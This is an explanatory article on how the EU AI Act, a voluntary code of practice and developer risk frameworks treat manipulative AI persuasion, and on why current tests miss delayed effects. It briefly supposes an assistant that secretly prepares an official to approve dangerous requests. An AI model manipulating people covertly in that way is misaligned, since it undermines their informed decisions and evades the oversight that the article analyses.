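### The EU's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI. The ban covers subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, as well as deliberately manipulative or deceptive ones. It applies only if all of the following are true:

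- The technique is meant to distort someone's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The harm doesn't have to be immediate, and the Act's preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time. An assistant that secretly prepared an official to approve dangerous requests could therefore be illegal. The ban probably wouldn't cover a dormant attitude that never affected a decision.

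The ban would be hard to enforce when a decision comes long after a conversation, because a regulator would have to show that the conversation led to the decision. The ban also doesn't require developers to run any particular test before releasing a model.

A voluntary EU code of practice, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess the risk of "harmful manipulation", including attempts to influence high-stakes decision-makers and influence that people can't reasonably detect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. It doesn't specify how long after a conversation developers should look for effects.

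### What developers test

AI developers have treated persuasion very differently in their risk frameworks. OpenAI tracked it as a potentially catastrophic capability until April 2025, when it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and said it would address it through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold to its framework for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models in its October 2024 policy, but said the capability was not yet understood well enough for a formal commitment.

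Google DeepMind's threshold refers to changes over the course of interactions with a model, which could include gradual influence. It doesn't specifically mention effects that first appear after the interactions end.

The published tests that Linch discusses are no better suited to finding delayed or conditional effects, because they measure either the quality of an argument or an immediate change of opinion. OpenAI had contractors rate ChangeMyView-style arguments written by its models, and GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile compared with human writers. Anthropic measured how far people's agreement moved after they read an argument by Claude 3 or by a person, and found that the two had roughly equal effects.

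Outside researchers have tested whether models will attempt harmful persuasion. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that recent GPT and Claude models almost always refused to persuade on topics such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Such tests are useful for preventing misuse, but they measure whether a model will attempt persuasion, not how the attempt affects people.

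*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first published in June, compared AI with debaters and canvassers and included the longest follow-up of people persuaded by AI. Several researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked on the study. A developer that has already paid people to talk to its model could also follow up by sending them a second survey, as long as it included those whose opinions hadn't changed at first.
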